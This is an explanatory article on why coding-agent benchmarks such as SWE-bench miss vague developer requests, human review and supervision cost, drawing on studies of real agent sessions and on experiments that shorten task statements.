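# Why coding benchmarks miss vague requests, human review and supervision cost

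## What does a coding benchmark score measure?

A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks whose answers are marked automatically. Companies that train language models use benchmarks to report how well a new model programs, and buyers use the scores to choose between models. Most scores now describe coding agents, which are language models that can read files, edit code and run commands in a software project to carry out a request. The usual benchmark gives the agent a detailed written task, leaves it alone until it finishes, and runs tests on the result. Developers at work, by contrast, mostly type a short request, correct the agent over several turns, and read the code before they accept it.

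### How a change gets into a project

Software projects keep their code in a repository, which stores files and the history of every change to them. Many open-source projects keep theirs on the website GitHub. When something breaks, or a user wants a new feature, someone opens an issue. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the most widely copied benchmark format, defines an issue as a digital ticket for tracking bugs, enhancements or other project goals. Issues range from a single sentence to several pages with error messages and steps for reproducing the fault.

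A developer then edits the code to produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to add and remove. The developer submits the patch to the project for review as a pull request, often with new tests, which are small programs that run some of the project's code and check that it behaves as it should.

The patch then goes to code review, where another developer reads it, asks questions and objects to problems such as a confusing name, a case the author forgot or a fix in the wrong file. The author revises the patch, and this process may repeat several times. A maintainer, who has authority to accept or reject changes, then either merges the pull request into the project or closes it. A patch normally has to pass the tests to be merged, but it usually has to meet other conditions too.

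An agent can take over the middle of this process, from reading the issue to writing the patch. The model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and instructions, runs each command the model writes, returns the output and repeats until the model stops. The scaffold's design can change the score considerably. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, cite a custom scaffold that raised Claude 3.7's score from 62.3% to 70.2% on the same tasks, and a switch between two public scaffolds that raised GPT-4o's from 23% to 33.2%. A published score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, even when the announcement names only the model.

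### A bug in three forms

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo et al., 2026), a benchmark of conversations between agents and simulated developers, uses a small bug in which a program exports dates a day early because it converts the time zone twice. The other details here are illustrative.

Suppose a billing program stores each invoice's due date as midnight in the customer's time zone, converted to universal time (UTC). For a New York customer, midnight on 14 July is 04:00 UTC. The export code should subtract four hours once, but it subtracts them twice, gets 20:00 on 13 July, and writes 13 July in the file. For a Berlin customer, the code adds two hours twice, which turns 22:00 UTC on 13 July into 02:00 on 14 July, so the date in the file is still correct.

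A careful user might file this issue:

> Exported due dates are one day early for US accounts. When an account's time zone is set to New York, an invoice due 14 July 2026 exports to CSV with 2026-07-13 in the due_date column instead of 2026-07-14. The invoice page shows the right date, and accounts set to Berlin export correctly. Maybe the time zone conversion runs twice?

A developer with an agent already open in the repository might type only this, which is how Wu and colleagues word the vague version:

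> The export looks off.

And a test for the same bug might look like this:

```python
def test_due_date_in_new_york():
    # midnight on 14 July in New York is 04:00 UTC
    invoice = Invoice(due=utc(2026, 7, 14, 4, 0))
    row = export_row(invoice, timezone="America/New_York")
    assert row["due_date"] == "2026-07-14"
```

The test accepts only one exact value. Anyone who has read the issue could work out that value, but someone with only the short message wouldn't know that dates are involved or which customers see the fault. The short message is an underspecified request, meaning one that omits information needed to decide what a correct result is.

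### One task, step by step

To build SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each human fix, and dropped any pull request where no test went from failing to passing. The remaining 2,294 became the benchmark's tasks.

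If the date bug were one of them, the evaluation would run as follows.

1. The evaluation software resets the repository to its state just before the human fix, with the bug still in it.
2. The agent receives that code and a task statement, the text a benchmark gives the agent to say what is wanted. In SWE-bench this is the issue's title and description, plus any comments that people posted before work on the fix began. Here it would be the long report.
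3. The agent looks for the cause, edits the code and hands back a patch. It sees neither the gold patch, which is the human-written change that originally solved the task, nor the hidden tests, which decide whether its own change counts as correct.
4. The software takes a clean copy of the old code, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's patch and runs everything.

The hidden tests come in two sets. Fail-to-pass tests, such as the New York test, fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is applied. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the gold patch, so they catch a fix that breaks something else. A test that Berlin invoices keep their date would belong in this second set. If an agent simply added a day to every exported date, the New York test would pass, but Berlin's 14 July would become 15 July and the patch would fail.

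A patch resolves a task only if the patched repository passes every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test. Wu and colleagues write this rule as *t*(*b* ⊕ *ĝ*) = 1 for every test *t* in *F* ∪ *P*. Here *b* is the repository before the fix, *ĝ* is the agent's patch, *b* ⊕ *ĝ* is the repository with the patch applied, *F* and *P* are the sets of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, and 1 means that the test passes.

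SWE-bench gives no partial credit. A patch that fixes the reported bug but breaks an older feature scores zero, as does a patch that does nothing or can't be applied. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so most of the tests check that existing features still work.

The resolve rate is the share of benchmark tasks for which all the required hidden tests pass. A resolve rate of 60% on 500 tasks means that 300 patches passed all their required tests. The rate measures how often a particular model and scaffold, given a written issue and no further help, produce a change that behaves correctly in the cases the tests cover.

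### From short puzzles to SWE-bench Pro

Earlier coding benchmarks were much smaller in scope. HumanEval, from 2021, asks for single functions, and Jimenez and colleagues objected that most such problems are self-contained and take only a few lines to solve. Their tasks use codebases that average 438,000 lines, so much of the work is finding where to edit. The human-written fixes average only about 33 lines.

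"SWE-bench: Can Language Models Resolve Real-World GitHub Issues?" reported in 2023 that the best model tested, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. The score was low partly because the models could not explore the repository or run anything. They had to write the patch from files picked by a keyword search, and at one setting the search missed every file that needed editing in almost half of the tasks.

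Some tasks were also unfair, because the issue was unclear or the tests checked for something the issue never mentioned. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. For about a year and a half, most model announcements led with the score on this set. Its tasks are small. According to Brand and Denain, the reviewers judged that an engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them, and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django.

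By February 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, and OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some tests reject correct solutions and that models had seen the answers in training. It recommends SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with fewer, but still some, signs of leaked answers. Pro has different tasks but the same format, in which a model receives one request and submits one patch, which is checked by hidden tests.

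### Performance in late 2026

Scores on a fixed set of tasks stop being informative once the best models solve nearly all of them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure called the time horizon, which has no built-in maximum. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines it as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a range of tasks and gives the same tasks to models.

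*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, concludes that public models are improving fast at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in METR's original results, the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. By comparison, most Verified tasks would take an engineer less than an hour.

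The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian adds that increases by the same multiple are not equally hard. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

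A time horizon describes how long a task takes a person, and it applies to work that a program can check. It does not measure how long an agent can run without supervision or how much time it saves someone. Results are weaker on work that needs judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The same article mentions an OpenAI finding that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set.

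### What the score leaves out

An agent that resolves the date-export task works from the long report, after somebody else has already noticed that only American accounts were affected and guessed at a double conversion. SWE-bench keeps its requests at roughly this level of detail, with task statements that average 195 words. The review behind Verified also removed issues that were hard to interpret. Brand and Denain accept that a benchmark needs such a filter but point out that it leaves a biased sample of real coding, with clear issues and unambiguous solutions. The resolve rate therefore does not directly measure what the same agent would do with a vague request like "The export looks off."

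The score also doesn't measure whether a maintainer would accept the patch, and maintainers do turn down patches that pass every test. One agent might delete the duplicate conversion, while another might leave both conversions in and add a special case that undoes the second one for American time zones. Both patches put 14 July in the file for New York and for Berlin, so both count as resolved. A maintainer would probably merge the deletion and send the special case back.

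A benchmark score doesn't count human time. Writing the long report might have taken someone a quarter of an hour, and in a real session the developer would also answer the agent's questions, read the patch and ask for corrections. All the human time spent specifying, watching, answering, reviewing and correcting an agent's work is its supervision cost. Two agents can have the same resolve rate and very different supervision costs. If one fixes the export by removing a single line and the other rewrites the whole export module in 400 lines, they get the same mark, even though the second patch takes the developer all morning to read.

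## What do developers ask coding agents to do?

In recorded sessions, developers ask coding agents for many things besides patches, usually in several short messages. The most detailed public recordings come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), in which a Stanford group collected sessions from developers who had installed Entire. This open-source tool saves a transcript of everything the developer and the agent did, links it to the resulting commits (saved sets of changes in a repository's history), and marks which committed lines the agent wrote. When developers publish these records on GitHub, the researchers' software finds and downloads them.

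By September 2026 the dataset held nearly 18,000 sessions from 589 users and more than 700 repositories. The users had typed over 229,000 prompts, and the agents had made 2 million tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or running a command.

Developers had to opt in, so the dataset covers early adopters working in public. It contains no private company code. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and about 16% came from Entire's own repository. Some of the worst sessions are also missing, because a developer who gives up and discards everything never commits the log.

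The share of agent-written code that ended up in commits rose from 44.3% in the dataset's first release, in April, to 59.4% in the September release. The September release has more than three times as many sessions, and Claude Code makes up a smaller share of it, so we can't attribute the rise to better agents alone.

### The requests

Baumann and colleagues used a language model to label each prompt with its main intent. Understanding existing code was the most common specific intent, at 18.2% of prompts. Git operations, such as committing and merging changes, made up 12.6%, and creating new code and debugging made up 12.1% each. Refactoring, writing tests and connecting systems were less common. SWE-bench and its successors mostly test debugging and new code, which together made up about a quarter of these prompts.

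The labelling model classified another 31.5% of prompts as "other". It received each prompt without the surrounding conversation, so it could not classify a reply like "yes, the second one". Its labels also matched human labels on only 76 of 100 test prompts, so the half-point gap between git operations and debugging is meaningless.

Coding makes up a larger share when researchers count whole sessions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classified about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by their overall purpose. About 56% were mainly about writing, fixing or testing code, 17% about operating software, 14% about planning or exploring, and 13% about analysing data or writing prose. The two counts are compatible because a session for fixing a bug can include several questions about how the code works.

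Developers often send coding agents very short messages. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 74,998 messages that developers sent to Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two assistants built into code editors. A third of the messages had 50 characters or fewer, and 9% had more than 1,000, often because the developer had pasted in an error log. Only 5.9% of messages asked for something new, while 24.8% asked for a change to code that already existed or was in progress. Tang and colleagues call this progressive specification, meaning that developers work out and state their requirements as they react to what the assistant produces. The sample leans towards hobby projects, as two-thirds of the repositories had a single contributor.

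### Who writes the code, and who is asking

Baumann and colleagues sort sessions into three coding modes according to who wrote the committed lines.

- In 41.1% of sessions the agent wrote 99% or more of them, which the paper calls vibe coding.
- In 33.9% the developer and the agent both contributed.
- In 25.0% the developer wrote every line and used the agent to explain code, find bugs or handle git.

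A benchmark that scores patches is a poor measure of how useful an agent is in that last quarter of sessions. Vibe coding has grown from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

The paper also sorts users into types. Expert nitpickers keep the same goal and send precise corrections. Vague requesters give broad instructions and leave the decisions to the agent, and mind changers switch goals partway. Expert nitpickers are the most common type, even in vibe coding sessions, where they make up 36.7%. Mind changers account for 4.6% of vibe coding sessions and 8.0% of the others. These labels are rough, since two human annotators agreed on only 71 of 90 sessions, but they suggest that a short first request often comes from someone who knows what they want and hasn't yet said all of it.

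### After the request

A turn is one user message plus everything the agent does in response. Baumann and colleagues measured what happened in each turn and what became of the agent's code. The per-turn figures only cover Claude Code sessions.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pushback | User messages that correct, reject or report a failure in what the agent just did | 45.7% of turns |
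| Interruption | Turns in which the user stops the agent before it finishes | 4.5% of turns |
| Clarifying question | Turns in which the agent stops to ask the user something | 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on coding mode |
| Coding efficiency | Agent-written lines that reach a commit, divided by all the lines the agent wrote | 59.4% |
| Code survival rate | Agent-written lines that reach a commit, divided by the agent-written lines still present when the agent finished | 65.4% |

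The last two measures differ in how they treat code that the agent replaces. Suppose an agent writes 200 lines, then overwrites 20 of them, and the developer commits 120 of the remaining 180. Its coding efficiency is 120/200, or 60%, and its code survival rate is 120/180, or 67%. The agent's own rewrites therefore lower the coding efficiency figure (59.4%) but not the code survival figure (65.4%), which measures only how much of the finished work people kept.

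People deleted 29.8% of all the code the agents wrote, which accounts for most of the lost code. The researchers checked 100 of these deletions by hand, and in 92 of them nothing like the deleted code appeared in the commit. Both rates leave out sessions where the developer wrote everything and cover only the 47.7% of sessions in which the researchers could match lines to commits unambiguously.

Neither rate is a clean measure of quality. Some deleted code did its job, such as a throwaway script that helped find a bug, and some code survives because nobody looked at it closely. Coding efficiency is higher in vibe coding (65.0%) than in shared work (55.9%), which Baumann and colleagues say could reflect either better-targeted output or less scrutiny.

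### Most sessions still end reasonably well

Ratings of whole sessions were much more favourable than these figures. Baumann and colleagues had a language model read each full transcript and rate the session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored 50 or more. Human annotators rated 100 sessions and gave 88 of them a score of at least 50.

But 50 is a low threshold, because the scoring instructions give 50 to 69 to an agent that made meaningful progress but left a significant part unfinished or a known defect in place. The data is also missing abandoned sessions. If those made up a fifth of the true total and each deserved a zero, the average score would fall from 73.2 to 58.6.

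In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, the success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Among sessions that changed code, people in software jobs reached at least partial success 89% of the time. The rate was 34% when Anthropic required full success and hard evidence of it, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. Many of the other sessions may have succeeded without leaving such evidence, so the true rate of full success is probably between the two.

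A session can include frequent pushback and still get a high success rating, because the rating mostly reflects the final result. SWE-chat sessions average about 13 prompts, although a few very long ones raise the average. In a 13-prompt session, a developer can correct the agent five or six times and still finish with working code.

### Does pushback mean the agent failed?

Pushback often reports a failure, but the 46% figure is not a failure rate, because the labelling instructions in SWE-chat also count a change of requirements in the middle of a task as a correction. The developer with the date-export bug reports a failure by writing "Still wrong for New York", but "Actually, put the day before the month" also counts as pushback, even though the agent couldn't have known to do that. The instructions exclude ordinary next steps, such as asking for a different button colour, so the figure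 doesn't count every follow-up request.

The labels contain errors as well. Two people agreed on whether a message was pushback for 85 of 90 messages, but the small model that labelled the full dataset matched the human answer on only 79 of 100.

*LiveAsset* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) looked more closely at what such messages contain. It sampled 1,000 follow-up messages from SWE-chat and kept 331 that corrected or clarified something. A little over half of these (178) pointed out something wrong with the work, and 43 of the 178 also stated what the user wanted. Another 152 stated a preference, a requirement or some context without pointing to any fault. Liu and colleagues chose their messages by their own criteria, so the split applies only loosely to the 46%.

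Tang and colleagues used different categories and got a lower figure for complaints. In 24.0% of the messages in their data, developers reported that something was broken, and in 7.2% they redirected an assistant whose code ran but didn't do what they wanted. Some messages have both labels, so together they cover at most 31.2%.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Users also mentioned a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changes beyond what they had asked for (51%). An agent can misunderstand a task because it was careless or because the request left too much out, and a label on the user's reply doesn't show which.

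Some of the pushback was avoidable. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, replayed 89 recorded sessions with a language model playing the developer. They told one agent to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and another to avoid them. On a score that rewards finishing the user's goals with fewer messages, the second agent won 66.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. However, it knew the objections in advance, which no agent does in a real session.

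Pushback is best read as a measure of how often the developer has to steer the agent. Whether the agent made a mistake or the developer had a new idea, the developer had to read the result, notice that it differed from what they wanted and type a message.

### How often do agents ask?

In SWE-chat, users interrupt Claude Code more often than it stops to ask them a question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found the reverse in a sample of 500,000 sessions. It also found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

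Baumann and colleagues call the disagreement surprising. Part of it may come from the samples, since Anthropic's data covers all kinds of Claude Code users and SWE-chat covers a few hundred people working in public. The two may also define clarifying questions differently. SWE-chat's example of one is a call to a tool that shows the user a list of options. If the count relies on that tool, it misses questions that the agent types as ordinary text. Anthropic had Claude read the sessions and judge why the agent had stopped, which would catch more questions but could also count other kinds of stops.

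Even in Anthropic's figures, few of Claude Code's stops were directly about an unclear request. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather test results or diagnostic information in 21%, and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%. When people interrupted it, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

Interruptions don't always mean that something has gone badly wrong. Newer users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from checking every action beforehand to letting the agent run and stepping in when they see a problem.

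The median turn in Anthropic's data lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes the previous autumn. Among Anthropic's own staff, the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. In SWE-chat, by contrast, the rates of pushback, interruption and questions stayed roughly level from January to September 2026, while models improved a great deal. Developers may have been giving the better models harder work.

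### Requests change type within a session

Researchers at JetBrains, which makes code editors, could study people who had not chosen to publish their sessions. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) covers 4,782 sessions containing about 14,000 user messages. Of these sessions, 50.9% had a single message and 33% had three or more. First messages averaged 31 words and later ones 16 to 19, compared with 195 for a SWE-bench task statement.

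A language model assigned each message to one of 16 types. Bug fixes made up 25.9% of messages and new features 18.9%, for a total of 44.8%, compared with 93.8% of tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Developers in the longer sessions also switched between types. They might request a feature, ask how the code behaves now, and then move on to a plan and a review.

Slinko and colleagues describe such a pattern with a Task Flow, which consists of three distributions: how long sessions are, how common each type of request is, and how often one type follows another. They measured Task Flows in samples of 1,000 sessions from each of three public collections, and none matched that of their own JetBrains sessions. In SWE-chat, 698 of the 1,000 sessions had at least three messages, about twice the JetBrains share, and users mostly asked the agent to run things or make plans. DataClaw consisted largely of short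 operational commands. The third collection, which comes from the same source as Tang and colleagues' data, was closest to JetBrains but had more planning.

Slinko and colleagues conclude that no single mix of requests is realistic for everyone and a benchmark should state whose work it imitates. This also applies to newer benchmarks that draw on SWE-chat, such as *SWE-Together* (2026) and *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), because they reflect the habits of SWE-chat's users.

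To measure how closely a benchmark matches its target users, the JetBrains team proposes a score from 0 to 100:

TFAS = 100 × (*S*<sub>L</sub> × *S*<sub>T</sub> × *S*<sub>R</sub>)<sup>1/3</sup>

The three terms compare session lengths, request types and transitions between types. Each equals 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The terms are multiplied, so a complete mismatch on any one makes the score zero. The original SWE-bench Pro tasks score zero because each has one message, while the target sessions have at least three. That result depends on the choice of target, though. Half of all the JetBrains sessions had only one message, so one message is a realistic length for many uses.

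The team then tested whether splitting a task across several messages changes the results. They took 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks and had a language model split each task statement into three consecutive messages without adding or dropping requirements. Four models attempted both versions three times, with the same scaffold and hidden tests. Splitting the prompt roughly doubled the cost of running the agent. Resolve rates rose for some models and fell for others. Most of these changes were no larger than the variation between repeated runs, and the team ran no significance tests.

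Rewording could also have affected the results, so a control gives the agent the three rewritten parts joined into one message. Comparing the control with the original shows the effect of rewording, and comparing it with the split version shows the effect of sending the parts one at a time. The team ran the control only once for each of three models, which is too few runs to detect small effects.

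The pilot gives some support to existing benchmarks, because these models finished about as many tasks when the specification arrived in pieces as when it arrived all at once. But the test was mild, because the agent still received every requirement and the messages were fixed in advance. A developer who types "The export looks off" may not mention time zones until the agent asks or gets the fix wrong.

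## How much do scores fall when requests are written as developers write them?

The share of benchmark tasks that seven language models resolved fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points when the requests contained only what developers usually write. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) measured this by changing only the request and keeping each task's repository, gold patch and hidden tests the same.

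Comparing benchmark scores with results from real sessions couldn't isolate the effect of how a request is written, because real sessions also differ in project and difficulty. If only the request changes, and an agent resolves the date-export task from the long report but fails it from a short message, the failure must be due to the message or to chance. Kim and colleagues ran each model three times on each version to reduce the role of chance.

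### What real requests leave out

The real requests came from SWE-chat. The team used only the first prompt of each session, since a benchmark agent also gets just one message, and kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or debugging. It then removed more than half of these because people hadn't written them. Most of those removed were plans that Claude Code had generated or prompts that another tool had wrapped in its own text. The team compared the remaining 718 prompts with 1,229 task statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

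GPT-5.4 sorted the contents of each request into categories based on GitHub's standard issue templates. For each of the five kinds of information a bug report can contain, the table gives an example from the date-export bug and the share of bug reports that contain that kind of information. The environment line was added to the example for illustration.

| Information | Date-export example | Developers' prompts | Benchmark task statements |
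|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | Exported due dates are wrong for US accounts. | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Desired behaviour | The export should show the same date as the invoice page. | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Reproduction steps | Set an account to New York and export an invoice due 14 July 2026. | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Environment details | The program runs on Python 3.13. | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Additional information | Accounts set to Berlin export correctly. | 26.9% | 47.8% |

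The information in feature requests falls into only three categories: the requested feature, the motivation for it, and additional information. A motivation appeared in 8.9% of developers' feature requests and 96.1% of the benchmark's.

Across both types, 88% of developers' prompts contained only a problem statement (for a feature request, the description of the feature) and sometimes additional information, such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark's task statements were that sparse. About 87% of the prompts were casual and half were commands, while 94% of the task statements were formal and most just described a situation.

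### How the team rewrote the tasks

GPT-5.4 sorted each line of a task statement into the same categories without changing the words. It then rewrote the text as casual, confident instructions, but left code, error messages and file paths unchanged. This let Kim and colleagues assemble many versions of each task, such as the problem statement alone or with the desired behaviour. They call the versions of one task a task family.

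This method can't supply information missing from the original statement, so the team needed statements that filled every category. It found 302, and another 101 bug reports that lacked only environment details, which the team took from the software environment where the benchmark runs the task.

Two people checked 100 samples from each stage of the process. A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then checked all 403 candidates, and the team dropped 22 that contained clearly miscategorized text. The final set has 381 families, with 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests.

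The selection did not favour easy tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro resolved 53.9% of the selected tasks from their original statements, compared with 63.0% of the tasks left out. The human fixes for the selected tasks were also longer, averaging 134 changed lines against 94.

For the main comparison, each task had one short version. For 278 tasks this was the problem statement alone, and for the other 103 it also included additional information, roughly matching the mix in the real prompts. One of the shortest is a request to add a `skip-checks` option to Django's `runserver` command, with no reason or further detail.

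### Every model did worse

All seven models worked in the same simple scaffold, which let them run commands and little else. The table gives the average resolve rate over three runs, with the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Original statement | Short request | Change | Change on bug fixes | Change on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
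| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro resolved about 205 of the 381 tasks when given the original statements and about 175 when given the short requests. The models' scores fell by between 10% and 16% of their original values. The average drop was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 points for features.

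The short requests also raised the cost per task for six of the seven models, by an average of 6.2%. These agents took a few more steps, but the extra exploration didn't make up for the missing information. Claude Haiku 4.5 cost slightly less to run.

MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus. It cost 6.5 cents per task, compared with 16.1 cents for Qwen3.7 Plus. A buyer who relied on the original ranking could therefore have paid more than twice as much for no measurable benefit.

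The evidence for the change in rank is weak, though. MiMo's new lead over Qwen is half a point, and each model's score varied by about a point between runs. Kim and colleagues found a statistically significant shift between these two models (p = 0.04), but seven models form 21 pairs, and at least one of 21 comparisons will often produce a result that strong by chance. The other six models stayed in the same order, so the original scores would have been a good guide for most choices.

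### Which missing information matters?

To find out what caused the drop, Kim and colleagues tested the two DeepSeek and two MiMo models on requests with one category of information removed at a time. They started with a version that kept all the information but used the casual style. On bug fixes, the models scored the same on average as with the original requests. On features, they scored 1.8 points lower on average, but some models improved and none of the differences was statistically significant. Casual wording alone therefore seems to have little effect on scores.

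Removing the additional information, the environment details and the reproduction steps from bug reports lowered scores by only 1.8 points in total. No single removal caused a significant drop, and MiMo V2.5 did better without the environment details. Reproduction steps may still be essential for particular bugs, but they made little difference on average.

Removing the desired behaviour lowered the resolve rate by 8.0 points on average, and the drop was significant for all four models. The drop didn't depend on the order of removal. For the two DeepSeek models, adding the desired behaviour to five different combinations of the other categories always raised the resolve rate, by between 6.4 and 10.4 points.

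The date-export bug shows how this can happen. Suppose a developer types:

> Fix the due dates in the CSV export. They're wrong for US accounts.

An agent might decide that exported dates should use universal time and remove the time zone conversion altogether. The New York invoice would then show 14 July, as it should. But midnight on 14 July in Berlin is 22:00 on 13 July in universal time, so the Berlin invoice would now show 13 July and the patch would fail. The developer could have prevented this with one more sentence:

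> The export should show the same date as the invoice page.

Knowing that the program runs on Python 3.13 would not have helped.

For feature requests, removing the motivation lowered scores by 3.4 points on average. This result is weaker because DeepSeek V4 Flash's score fell by 7.1 points while the other three fell by 1.8 to 2.8, and only Flash's drop was significant on its own. Kim and colleagues suggest that motivation matters less here because a feature request already describes what the developer wants. For example, a request for a time zone column in the export specifies what to add. A motivation such as "our Berlin accountants can't tell which day a New York invoice is due" mainly clarifies what the column should contain.

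For both types of task, the kind of information in a request affected scores more than the amount. On bug fixes, scores were 3.8 to 6.1 points higher when the problem statement came with the desired behaviour than when it came with additional information.

### Would the drop be the same in practice?

The 8-point drop from deleting the desired behaviour may be larger than the drop for ordinary requests. Every bug report in the set originally stated the desired behaviour, presumably because its author thought it needed saying. Developers often leave it out when it is obvious, as in "this crashes on empty input, fix it", so the typical omission probably lowers scores less.

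The hidden tests could also inflate the drop. SWE-bench Pro gives each task a list of requirements describing behaviour that the tests check, and the shortened requests can omit some of them. If a test checks for an exact error message that appeared only in an omitted requirement, failing it doesn't mean the agent did poor work. The team reduced this problem by still giving agents Pro's separate notes on function names and inputs when a task had them.

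The short requests in RealSWE are still fairly long, averaging 1,417 characters, or roughly 200 words, partly because they keep pasted code and error messages. SWE-chat prompts have a similar average of 1,427 characters. But the first messages that Slinko and colleagues studied at JetBrains averaged only 31 words, and scores could fall further for developers who write that briefly.

Using a model to rewrite the requests is less of a concern. If the rewriting had damaged the tasks, scores should have been clearly lower on the casual versions that kept all the information than on the originals, and they weren't.

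The experiment also allowed only one message, so it measures the agent's first attempt. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) gave agents shortened requests and a simulated user who knew the full issue. GPT-5-mini resolved 34.3% of tasks in a standard scaffold and 54.2% in one designed to ask questions. If agents could ask questions, some of the added failures in RealSWE would therefore become successes after extra conversation, which takes the developer's time.

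### Removing information systematically

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, took a different approach and deleted the details that agents were most likely to need. A language model first picks out pieces of a task statement and labels each one as a goal, a constraint, an input or context. Then it gives each piece two scores, both of which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task would go if the agent used a wrong value, and guessability is how easily the agent could work out the right one. The two combine into a priority:

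priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

In the date-export task, the expected date might have a criticality of 1 and a guessability of 0.5, which gives it a priority of 0.5. The name of the `due_date` column is just as critical, but the agent can read it in the code, so its guessability is 1. Its priority is therefore 0, and there is little point in deleting it.

After the model deletes one or two pieces, agents attempt the new version several times. Pu and colleagues call a version outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if some attempts succeed and the results vary, and benign if the agents reliably work out what is missing. A further check removes versions that have become a different, valid task.

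The team made 100 versions of 75 SWE-bench Pro tasks and tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On average, the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in three attempts fell from 91% to 73%. It rose to 79% when the agents could ask a simulated user questions.

The team chose the mix of 31 outcome-critical, 34 divergent and 35 benign versions, so this 18-point drop doesn't estimate how far scores would fall on ordinary requests. GPT-5.2 solved none of the outcome-critical versions and all of the others, so its score of 69% is just the share of versions that were divergent or benign. If 50 of the 100 versions had been outcome-critical, it would presumably have scored about 50%.

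Averaged over the four models, the success rate was 61% when the deleted information concerned the goal, 75% when it concerned constraints and 84% when it concerned inputs. Goal information includes what the result should contain and what counts as success, so it overlaps with desired behaviour in RealSWE, and both studies find that losing it lowers scores the most. An agent can often find a missing file name by searching the repository, but the repository may not show what the developer wants.

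Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the outcome-critical versions, while GPT-5.2 solved none. One model can therefore infer some details that look essential in another model's results.

### Do newer models cope better?

Kim and colleagues tested none of the leading models, and the models in LHAW date from late 2025. A stronger model might infer more from the repository, but it might also be more likely to act on a wrong guess.

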